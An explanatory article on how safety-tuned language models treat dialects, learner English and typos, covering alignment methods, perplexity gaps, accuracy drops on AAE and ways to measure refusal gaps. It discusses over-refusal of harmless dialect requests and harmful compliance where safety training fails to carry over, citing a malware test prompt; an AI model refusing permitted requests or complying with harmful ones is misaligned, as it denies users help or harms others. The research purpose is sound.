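# How safety-tuned language models handle non-standard English

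## What do safety tuning, non-standard English and distribution shift mean?

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful text. Developers mostly use examples in standard English, but people also write to chatbots in dialects, learner English and slang, and with many typing mistakes. Researchers study whether a model still behaves safely and answers as well when the wording changes in these ways.

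Suppose a tenant with ants in the kitchen asks a chatbot for advice. The four invented wordings below all make the same harmless request.

| Form of English | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | Ants are always getting into my kitchen, and my landlord is away. How can I kill them? |
| African American English | Ants be getting into my kitchen, and my landlord away. How can I kill them? |
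| Singapore English | My kitchen always got ants one, and landlord not here leh. How to kill them ah? |
| Misspelled English | ants are alwyas geting into my kichen and my landlord is away. how can i kil them |

Standard American English (SAE) is the prestige written variety that most studies use for comparison. African American English (AAE), which some sources call AAVE or AAL, is a variety that many Black Americans speak. AAE uses "be" to mark something that happens again and again, which linguists call habitual "be". AAE speakers can also leave out the copula, the verb that links a subject to its description, as in "My landlord away". "She be telling people she eight", an example in APiCS Online's *African American English / Uses of the habitual marker*, has both features.

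In the Singapore English wording, "one", "leh" and "ah" are discourse particles, short words at the end of a sentence or clause that convey tone or attitude. Foo and Ng (2024) point out in *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* that Colloquial Singapore English, or Singlish, relies heavily on these particles for meaning. The wording also omits "my" or "the" before "landlord". The misspelled wording keeps SAE grammar and departs from the standard only in its letters and punctuation.

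### Dialects follow rules

Habitual "be" differs in meaning from "is". According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a remark about pools in general, but reject it about one particular pool, because that pool's location is permanent rather than recurring.

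Copula absence also has limits, and speakers almost always keep the verb in "I'm" and "it's". Bender, in a doctoral thesis on the subject, describes both absolute grammatical restrictions and strong statistical ones. *Linguistic Constraints on Children's Overt Marking of BE by Dialect and Age* (Roy, Oetting and Moland, 2012) lists person, number, tense and the possibility of contraction among the factors that affect whether adults who speak non-mainstream dialects pronounce the verb.

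Singlish is just as orderly. Chow and Bond (2022), in *Singlish Where Got Rules One?*, sorted its sentence-final particles into four groups by the order in which they can follow one another. "He always like that one làh" is a Singlish sentence, but it would not be if it ended in "làh one". Chow and Bond then adapted a computer grammar of standard English to Singlish and compared the two. The standard grammar produced some analysis for 82.1% of 585 test sentences, slightly more than the Singlish grammar's 80.5%. But when they checked 30 sentences by hand, the standard grammar had the right analysis for 14 and the Singlish grammar for 21. A program can therefore accept a dialect sentence and still misread it, as when the standard grammar treated the "tank" of "buay tank", which means "cannot stand", as the ordinary English noun.

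"Non-standard" is therefore a social label and does not mean "incorrect". When the school board of Oakland, California, decided in December 1996 to recognise AAE, under the name "Ebonics", members of the public called it "lazy English", according to Discover's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers, attributes obstacles to learning to negative attitudes towards AAE rather than to AAE itself. Singlish has also been stigmatised, and a government-backed campaign discouraged it as "broken English".

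*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier linguists in treating standard English as an idealisation, modelled on writing, that no real community speaks. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) avoids the word "non-standard" and contrasts African American Language with "White Mainstream English". Varieties of English also don't correspond exactly to groups of people. *Social Dialects*, a statement from ASHA, the American association for speech and hearing professionals, stresses that not all Black people speak African American English (AAE) and that the varieties of English share most of their features.

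Varieties of English differ from SAE in different ways and to different degrees, so a language model's test result on one variety is weak evidence about another. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, describes Indian English as close to SAE in grammar, with its own word choices and pronunciation. Jamaican English has different pronouns, its own tense markers before the verb and a largely different vocabulary. Chicano English shows the influence of Spanish at every level. Singlish differs from SAE in many sentence structures at once. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) gives this as the likely reason models did worst on Singlish among the dialects it tested.

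Learner English and typing errors are both distinct from dialect. Learners aim for the standard but have not fully mastered it, and their errors often follow their first language and may change the meaning. Typing errors are closer to random, and writers would correct most of them on rereading. Randomly swapping letters in SAE prompts therefore does not test how a model handles dialect. Real messages can mix these categories, though. One text that Deas and colleagues collected begins "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone", which omits the copula twice, and later spells "that's the" as "dats thee".

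### How a model acquires its safety behaviour

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text from a large collection of documents. Little of that text is in AAE. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used web collection, reflect AAE. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so it might follow the request about ants with a second tenant's complaint. To get replies from base models, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) wrapped each prompt in a transcript introduced as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, which makes it possible to compare a base model with its later versions.

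Alignment is all the training that follows pretraining. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, divide it into two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts with example answers, so that it learns to give similar answers. They can include safety examples by pairing harmful prompts with refusals.

The next stage is preference tuning. Its data consist of prompts with two or more answers in order of preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. A common formula converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

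P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability that A is chosen over B is about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, this training tends to make the main model use that dialect less.

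Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preference pairs to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. With either method, a safety example is a pair in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. Developers can also add pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal, for harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

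The "human feedback" used to train chat models sometimes comes from another language model. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr learned from GPT-4's judgements, and any bias in such judgements can pass into the models trained on them.

Safety examples are only one part of alignment, which complicates every comparison of a base model with a finished one. *Answering in the User's Variety* found that DPO made models less likely to adopt the user's spelling and informal register in all four model families on which the test was repeated. This change in style need not come from training on harmful requests. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers need two models that differ only in their safety examples.

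### Filters around the model

Public chatbots often have further layers. A harm detector, a separate classifier, may check the user's message before the main model receives it and the reply before the user sees it. Haq and Saldías (2026) note in *Dialect vs Demographics* that many deployed systems combine such classifiers with lexical triggers, words that can set off a block just by appearing. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, researchers fine-tuned AfroXLMR-base, a multilingual text model, into a harm detector that could guard a chatbot. They also trained a classifier for measurement, which sorts replies into refusals and non-refusals.

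A decoding constraint affects which words a language model chooses as it generates a reply. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The constraint is either a rule that bans some words or a second model that lowers the probability of words likely to lead to toxic text. It doesn't change the main model's parameters.

A refusal can thus come from training, a detector or a list of words, and the user may see the same apology in each case. Tests on a commercial chatbot measure the whole system, while tests on a downloadable model run without filters come closer to measuring the effect of its training.

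### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained a model and the inputs it meets in use. It helps to split a request into its content c, meaning what the person wants, and its form f, meaning the wording. The probability of a request is then

P(c, f) = P(c) × P(f | c)

where P(f | c) is the probability of a wording given the content. If users ask the same questions in AAE, P(f | c) changes and P(c) does not. If they ask about other things, such as local laws or a different kind of scam, P(c) changes as well. Real dialect use normally involves both, because communities differ in their concerns as well as in their grammar.

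Researchers handle this in different ways, each with drawbacks. Parallel prompts make the same request in two varieties, which holds the content fixed. Haq and Saldías reworded one SAE instruction into an AAE version that begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and contains neither habitual "be" nor an absent copula. They present their results as evidence about reactions to dialect cues, a narrower claim than one about natural AAE.

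Deas and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They gathered AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, song lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and four annotators who speak AAE rewrote them in standard English. This yielded 346 pairs in which the AAE is authentic. The team had to drop some texts because the annotators found no standard counterpart for them.

Fleisig and colleagues used writing by native speakers of ten varieties and did not make matched versions of the same text. Their Nigerian English came from personal letters, their Singapore English from text messages and their SAE from Reddit. The language is real, but a difference between varieties may partly come from comparing letters with text messages.

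Even a careful translation may lose some meaning. Deas and colleagues cite Grieser's finding that African American speakers discussing race-related issues may use grammatical features of AAE to emphasize race without mentioning it. Rewriting such a sentence in SAE removes that emphasis. Parallel prompts remain the best way to isolate the effect of wording, provided that people who speak the variety have checked that the two versions mean the same thing.

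### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a particular model. For a text of N words it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to word i after the words before it, and the sum runs over all N words. If a model gives the three words in "Sue usually sings" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. "Sue be singing" means nearly the same thing, but if the model doesn't expect "be" and gives it a probability of 1/256, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the product falls to 1/4096 and the perplexity rises to 16.

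*Universal Dependencies Parsing for Colloquial Singaporean English* (2017) used the same quantity in another form, the log probability of a sentence divided by its length, to pick out Singlish sentences from online text. An English language model rated the selected sentences about ten times less probable than ordinary English web text. The paper selected the sentences least like standard English, so the figure is a poor guide to typical Singlish.

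Text with high perplexity is unfamiliar to the model, but the model may still interpret it correctly. Specialist terminology can be as unexpected as a dialect. Models also split words into pieces, and a misspelled word often splits into more pieces than usual. This changes N, so perplexity per piece is not strictly comparable between a correctly spelled prompt and a misspelled one.

### Three ways to fail

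Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A chatbot over-refuses if it reacts to the word "kill" in the question about ants and offers no help. Harmful compliance means answering a request that the model's training should have led it to refuse, such as a request for an undetectable way to poison the landlord.

A model can also answer a harmless request badly. It might interpret "ants be getting into my kitchen", which means that ants keep getting in, as a single event and suggest wiping the counter, when the tenant needs to seal the gap in the wall. The tone of the answer can also be a problem. Fleisig and colleagues recruited native speakers of non-standard varieties, who found more condescension and poorer comprehension in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's replies to those varieties. Both models are now several generations old.

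Researchers have to measure these failures separately. A model that refused both harmless and harmful AAE prompts less often would over-refuse less but comply with more harmful requests, so whether it looked better or worse would depend on the prompts in the test. The dialect gap, the difference between a model's scores on the standard and dialectal versions of a task, can therefore favour dialect on one measure and SAE on another.

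These failures also arise at different stages. Poor answers can originate in the base model, which had little dialect text to learn from. Habitual refusal comes from alignment or an outer filter, because base models are not trained to refuse requests. When a model refuses a harmful request in SAE but answers it in AAE, its safety training has not carried over from the SAE wording to the AAE wording.

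## How much worse do models handle non-standard English to begin with?

Base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse anything, already predict non-standard English less well than standard English. Finished chatbots also answer fewer questions correctly when the questions are worded in AAE, the variety that most of the studies test. In 2026 tests, accuracy on reasoning problems fell by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. An earlier test found drops of 10 points or more in the humanities and social sciences. Researchers have to account for this gap before they attribute a model's trouble with dialect to safety tuning.

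### Why training text contains so little dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 public pretraining datasets for AAE. It labelled 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama as AAE, and its figure for C4 matched the earlier estimate of 0.07%. The highest share was 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, had 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

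These figures may be too high. Three annotators who speak AAE read samples of the C4 documents that the classifier had picked out. They found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave the highest probabilities. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

Much of the remaining AAE is also a poor guide to how people talk. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of those texts didn't seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating AAE on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which differ from how a person would ask a chatbot for help.

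Filtering is one reason for the scarcity. The developers of C4 discarded every page that contained a word from a block list, and Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this removed a disproportionate amount of AAE. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents labelled as AAE out of about 395 million in C4 without the block list, and 280,604 out of about 365 million with it. The list removed 37% of the AAE documents but less than 8% of all documents.

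The block list also changed the kind of AAE that remained. Copula absence was the most frequent AAE feature before filtering and became much rarer afterward. As intended, the list removed many texts that the annotators considered offensive or stereotyped. But the annotators still judged 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate for a model to generate, partly because writers had disguised listed words with asterisks or new spellings. The annotators often disagreed on this question, so the percentage is only rough.

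Newer filters use models to judge a page's language, toxicity or quality. Some score pages by perplexity and discard text that is too unexpected, which puts any rare variety at a disadvantage. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on equal numbers of AAE and standard English pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. Most favored transcripts of AAE conversations over tweets or lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online, so loosening the filters alone would not supply much everyday AAE.

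A toxicity filter is a safety measure, but developers apply it before alignment begins, so any harm it does is already present in the base model. Comparing that model with its safety-tuned version will not reveal that harm.

### How models process the same text in two dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how models process parallel texts at each stage, from splitting words to producing the final answer. Yang first checked that the texts meant roughly the same thing. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and Yang measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. SAE sentences scored above 0.98 against versions that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects. Real AAE tweets scored 0.92 against human rewrites in SAE, and unrelated documents scored 0.41. The check rules out gross mismatches, but it is coarse and could miss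 the difference between "Sue be singing" and "Sue is singing".

Yang next tested how well base models predict AAE, using nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The texts came from ReDial, a benchmark of reasoning problems in SAE and AAE that Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*.

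A model's loss on a text is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, and its unit is the nat. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Yang calculated the loss per token. All nine models had a higher loss on the AAE problems, by about 0.56 nats on average. As a ratio of perplexities, this is

PPL(AAE) / PPL(SAE) = e^0.56 ≈ 1.75

A model with a perplexity of 10 on the SAE problems would have a perplexity of about 17.5 on the AAE versions. The gap in individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, or perplexity ratios of 1.60 to 1.93. These are base models, so later safety tuning cannot have caused the gap.

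Larger models also have the gap. DeepMind found that the perplexity gap between AAE and standard English did not close as its 2021 language model, Gopher, grew. Lin and colleagues calculated perplexities of 9.4 for SAE and 17.5 for AAE with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although that model had already been aligned.

The gap depends heavily on the variety and the text. On everyday passages that the rule-based program had converted, Yang found a median perplexity ratio of 4.92 for Singapore English, 3.99 for Indian English, 3.13 for AAE, 2.10 for Appalachian English and 1.46 for Chicano English. A program that applies every rule it can may use more dialect features than a speaker would, so these ratios could overstate the difficulty of real messages.

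Yang also asked whether a model would learn the same thing from both versions of a problem. When a model trains on a document, the gradient specifies how much to adjust each parameter and in which direction. If dialect made no difference, the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem should produce similar gradients, and unrelated problems should produce less similar ones. Yang calculated gradients for the nine base models, compressed them and compared their directions. The table shows these results next to the median perplexity of each altered text relative to the SAE original.

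| Text compared with an SAE problem | Gradient similarity | Perplexity relative to SAE |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 | – |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| The same problem, 5% extra characters | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 | 0.92 |

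The gradient from an SAE problem was less similar to the gradient from its AAE version than to the gradient from an unrelated SAE problem. Yang concludes that changing the dialect disrupts learning more than changing the subject. Repeated wording may explain part of the result. ReDial's SAE problems reuse standard phrases such as "Write a function", which could make the gradients of unrelated problems more alike, and the AAE speakers reworded those phrases.

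Gradient similarity is also a poor measure of how hard a text is. Text in alternating capitals had the lowest similarity, yet the models predicted it slightly better per token than the original. Similarity between the two versions of a problem was almost uncorrelated (−0.013) with whether a model solved both. The loss gap is therefore stronger evidence that base models handle AAE worse.

### Do models split dialect words badly?

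One possible cause is the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens before the model reads it. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Yang compared seven tokenizers and found that AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average than their SAE versions. This extra splitting means AAE takes slightly more compute to process, and it breaks familiar words into less familiar parts.

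Two other varieties provide evidence against this as the main cause. Indian and Singapore English texts needed fewer tokens than their SAE counterparts but still had the highest perplexity ratios of the five dialects.

Yang directly tested whether the way models split words causes the accuracy gap by making nine instruction-tuned models read the ReDial problems one character at a time. If it did, the gap should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could still identify from a model's internal state whether the problem had been in SAE or AAE, with at least 86% accuracy in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

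However, the models were trained on text split by their usual tokenizers. The experiment shows that splitting text differently after training doesn't remove the gap, but not whether using a different tokenizer during training would have prevented it.

### Accuracy on reasoning problems

ReDial is the most careful test of whether unfamiliar wording leads to wrong answers. Lin and colleagues took 1,216 problems from seven existing benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite the problems so that they sounded natural but kept every number and condition, and chose people with a computer science background for the programming tasks. A problem about a school trip, for example, became "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip". Other AAE speakers checked the wording, then people who did not speak AAE checked that the essential information was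 still there, as did GPT-4o.

In late 2024 the team tested 13 aligned models. With a plain prompt, the models solved an average of 59.7% of the SAE problems and 52.9% of the AAE versions, a drop of 6.8 percentage points, or about 11% of the SAE score. The average drop was largest, at 9 points, on planning problems, which require comparing how long different sequences of steps take.

Prompting models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between SAE and AAE in some cases and widened it in others. GPT-4o's score on the planning problems fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE with a plain prompt, but only from 76.2% to 66.2% when it was told to reason step by step. The same instruction widened GPT-4's overall gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, had an overall gap of 2.6 points.

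Yang repeated the test with newer models on a corrected, multiple-choice version of ReDial. All eight models did worse in AAE, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model, with step-by-step reasoning | SAE | AAE | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
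| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the SAE problems wrong and 12.0% of the AAE ones. That gap of 3 points is small next to the 2024 results, but strong models make few errors, so a user who writes in AAE would still see about a third more of them. The 2024 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable because the format changed.

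Lin and colleagues traced some of the models' mistakes to grammar. A double negative such as "He don't take no breaks" could lead a model to reverse a condition. Other mistakes came from the way AAE speakers phrase requests. For example, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed that it specified the function's name. Phrases missing from textbook lists of AAE features predicted GPT-4o's performance losses better than the listed features did.

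This finding also raises a doubt about whether the rewrites match the original questions. One AAE speaker turned "encode the answer" into "wrap it up", which is less specific. If a few rewrites lost information this way, some of the gap would be due to vaguer questions. The checks on the data make it unlikely that this accounts for most of the gap.

Every model in these accuracy tests had gone through alignment, so the results don't show how much of the gap the base models already had. Some of it probably existed before alignment, because the loss measurements show that the base models had trouble predicting these same problems.

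### Knowledge questions and explanations

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to convert a much larger set of questions. The prompt contained rules and examples for 11 grammatical features of AAE and avoided spellings such as "dat". AAE speakers rated a sample of the results 7.97 out of 10 for realism. The team converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and 1,333 logic problems, then tested seven chat models on both versions.

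Accuracy fell by an average of 11.0 points in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and mathematics, and 3.8 on the logic problems. GPT-4 dropped from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science but only from 63.8% to 62.0% in logic. The conversion itself may have caused part of this loss. When the team translated the questions back into SAE, they measured 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals. The answer to an academic question can depend on a single precise term, so even a small loss of meaning could change it.

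The models also explained their answers to AAE questions differently. Zhou and colleagues found that these explanations scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on the Flesch scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives higher scores to text with shorter sentences and words. GPT-4's average rose from 40.5 to 48.5, which is still fairly difficult text but closer to the level of a final-year school student. These explanations also contained more tentative words and more words expressing positive emotion.

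Simpler language can help the reader, but this difference is a fault if a model assumes that a person who writes in AAE needs a simpler answer. The results on consistency are easier to interpret. The team asked 100 of the questions ten times each, and every model's answers varied more in AAE. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time in SAE and 76% in AAE.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* reported accuracy losses of up to 20% on multiple-choice questions in dialect. Three features explained most of the loss in several dialects: copula absence (leaving out "is" or "are"), "y'all", and "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a lot of ants in the kitchen". A model could therefore do well on a dialect text that lacks these features and badly on another text in the same dialect.

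In a smaller study, *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found almost no loss for AAE. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 100 factual questions in SAE, AAE and West African Pidgin English, which an estimated 140 million people speak. Automatic tools produced the AAE and Pidgin versions, and a speaker reviewed them.

| Model | Errors in SAE | Errors in AAE | Errors in West African Pidgin |
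|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

Only the Pidgin results for GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 differed significantly from their SAE results. In a question about NASA, one model mistook "Chai", a West African interjection, for a scientist's name. The models' answers rarely indicated that a question had not been understood, so a user would have had little warning.

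The AAE result does not contradict ReDial. With 100 questions and an error rate near 50%, chance alone moves the result by about 5 points either way, so the study could easily miss a loss of 3 points. The AAE versions were also close to the originals. In one example, the main changes were replacing a longer phrase with "what else pushin'" and dropping a question's auxiliary verb. Coggins and colleagues note that some of the reference answers were out of date, which raised the error rate in all three varieties.

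### Typing errors and informal style

Unfamiliarity with AAE does not seem to fully explain why models are less accurate on it. Yang tested nine small instruction-tuned models on ReDial and found that the AAE versions reduced accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random character errors, odd capitals and translations into other languages reduced it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yet the character errors and odd capitals made the models nearly as uncertain about the next token as AAE did, raising uncertainty by an average of 0.22 nats, compared with 0.29 nats for AAE.

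Lin and colleagues found a similar result in 2024. Even as they added more typing errors to the SAE problems, the larger models lost less accuracy than on the AAE versions. The team then used a program to insert AAE grammatical features into the SAE problems. Accuracy fell as the number of features rose, but the human rewrites were still harder than the program's versions with the most features.

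Dialect thus causes errors that random noise does not, probably because a model can often recover a misspelled word but may misinterpret an unfamiliar construction. The comparison doesn't fully isolate dialect, because AAE speakers rephrased whole sentences in a casual tone, while the typing errors left the sentence structure unchanged. A third version of each problem, in casual SAE, would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

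Informal style can also affect practical advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages to language models with changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and more colourful or uncertain wording, but kept the clinical facts the same. The models' treatment recommendations became less consistent and less accurate, and tended to shift towards less care for patients.

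Yang's study comes closest to tracing where the dialect gap begins, but its tests of predictions, gradients and internal states all used open models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, which Yang could inspect within a limited computing budget. Larger models and closed commercial ones may behave differently. Yang also tested reward models, whose preferences between SAE and AAE changed with the task. But Yang trained no models, so the study cannot establish which stage of training produced the gap. To find out, researchers would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with more AAE in the pretraining text or with a different tokenizer.

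## How can the effect of safety tuning be measured?

Researchers can measure the effect of safety tuning by giving the same requests, in SAE and in dialect, to two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included safety examples. If dialect users fare worse than SAE users by a wider margin with the safety-tuned copy, the tuning has widened the gap. But the result also depends on where the dialect text comes from, what the researchers count as a refusal, and chance. Each can change a score by several points, as much as many of the dialect effects researchers want to detect.

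### Four sources of dialect text

Researchers can obtain non-standard English by converting standard text with a program, asking speakers or a language model to rewrite it, or collecting what people have said or posted.

| Source | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based conversion | Same content, unlimited prompts, every grammatical change on record | Dialect vocabulary, spelling and tone; some sentences come out wrong |
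| Rewriting by speakers | Natural wording with nearly the same content | Slow and costly; tone and detail may change along with grammar |
| Rewriting by a language model | Cheap, and can imitate tone as well as grammar | May exaggerate the dialect; hard to tell what else changed |
| Natural speech or posts | Authentic language | No exact SAE counterpart, and topics differ too |

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that converts Standard American English into 50 English dialects. Its 189 rules come from eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and how common each one is in each variety. The program first labels the parts of speech in a sentence and works out which words depend on which. Each rule then rewrites one pattern, so that "He speaks English" becomes "He speak English". The program applies a rule every time if the atlas lists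 the feature as obligatory in the dialect, 30% of the time if the feature is rare, and 60% of the time if it is in between. Researchers can switch each rule on or off to find out which construction changes a model's behaviour.

The team asked 72 speakers of ten dialects to mark errors in about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were more than 95% accurate and none fell below 81%. Whole questions were correct less often, because one sentence can undergo many changes. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, which differs from SAE in more places. If each change is right 95% of the time, a sentence with eight changes is entirely right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Only one of the 72 speakers spoke urban AAE, so the check is weak evidence about the program's AAE.

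Speakers also corrected the faulty questions, which makes it possible to measure how much the errors affect the score. BERT, an early language model that the team had trained to answer questions in SAE, scored 77.2 out of 100 on the SAE questions, 70.8 on the program's Indian English version and 72.3 on the corrected version. The loss was therefore 6.4 points before correction and 4.9 after it. In Chicano English, the scores on the two versions differed by only 0.1 points.

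Conversion errors are a bigger problem in a safety test, where a single garbled word can hide what the user wants. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) uses Multi-VALUE to build a large test of disinformation detectors. The paper's example of its method is a question about developing malware to exploit weaknesses in antivirus software. The Welsh English version begins "How can She in antivirus software develop malware", which isn't valid in any variety of English. A model that fails to refuse this request may have failed to process the garbled wording correctly.

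Automatic quality filters catch some bad conversions but can distort the sample. The filter that Lucas and colleagues used passed 99.5% of the Hong Kong English texts but only 71.4% of the Chicano English ones. They suspect that quality measures developed on SAE treat small departures from it as mistakes. There may be a simpler reason, since the filter also rejects texts identical to the original, and Multi-VALUE had left 78% of the Chicano questions in the earlier study unchanged. Researchers who keep unchanged texts risk understating the dialect gap, because a test in which most pairs are identical will show almost none. They should report how many prompts the program altered.

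Speakers who rewrite prompts avoid these errors, but they may make the text more casual, as they did for ReDial. Haq and Saldías chose not to use speakers because uncontrolled rephrasing could make one version of a prompt harder than the other. They had a language model suggest wordings, checked these against linguistic descriptions, and tried to change as little as possible.

Even so, their versions differ in more than dialect. The SAE control lacks the greeting and the request for help that open the AAE instruction. Haq and Saldías say the Singlish instruction uses the particle "lah" and drops the subject "I", but the wording printed in the paper has "leh" and keeps the "I". Discrepancies like this are easy to miss unless researchers publish every prompt in full and speakers of the dialect read them.

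Natural text is the only source that shows how people really write, but researchers must put it into a prompt, and the prompt affects the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used paired AAE and SAE tweets. When Llama 3.1 8B was given the tweets one at a time, it refused to answer for 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the SAE ones. When it was given the same tweets in pairs, it refused for 11% of each, and the 3-point gap disappeared.

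### What to count

Once the prompts are ready, five measures answer different questions about them.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Refusal gap | Share of harmless prompts refused in dialect, minus the share refused in SAE |
| Harmful-compliance gap | Share of harmful prompts answered in dialect, minus the share answered in SAE |
| Flip rate | Pairs in which the model refuses one version and answers the other, divided by all pairs |
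| Worst-variety score | The model's score on the variety where it does worst |
| Change in the dialect gap | The gap with safety tuning, minus the gap without it |

The refusal gap and the harmful-compliance gap both compare failures, dialect minus SAE, so a positive number means the model serves dialect users worse. When comparing accuracy, researchers subtract the dialect score from the SAE score, so a positive number means the same thing.

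A small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. In the tweet study, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.46% of AAE prompts and 2.85% of SAE prompts after further training to reduce its bias. That gap of 2.6 points is slightly smaller than the gap between 42% and 39%, but the model refused AAE prompts almost twice as often as SAE prompts. Reports should therefore give both refusal rates as well as the gap.

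The worst-variety score matters because the average over many dialects can be high even when a model serves one community poorly. Lucas and colleagues trained detectors on one dialect and tested them on another, for 2,450 pairs of dialects. One detector, dEFEND, had an average F1 score of 88.1 out of 100 but scored 65.0 on its worst pair. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. But with only a few prompts per variety, the lowest of 50 scores will be low partly by chance, so each variety needs a large sample.

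The change in the dialect gap is the only one of the five measures that directly concerns safety tuning. If D and S are the failure rates in dialect and in SAE, it is

ΔG = (D_with − S_with) − (D_without − S_without)

The labels "with" and "without" refer to the copies trained with and without safety examples. The second bracket removes any gap the model already had, such as the trouble with AAE that comes from pretraining, and leaves the part that appeared with the safety examples. Researchers should calculate this part separately for harmless and harmful prompts.

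### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a safety-tuned model 1,000 harmless requests, each in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), and records whether it refuses. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Refused in SAE | Answered in SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in AAE | 30 | 40 |
| Answered in AAE | 20 | 910 |

The model refuses 70 requests (7%) in AAE and 50 (5%) in SAE, a refusal gap of 2 percentage points. It changes its decision on 40 + 20 = 60 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%.

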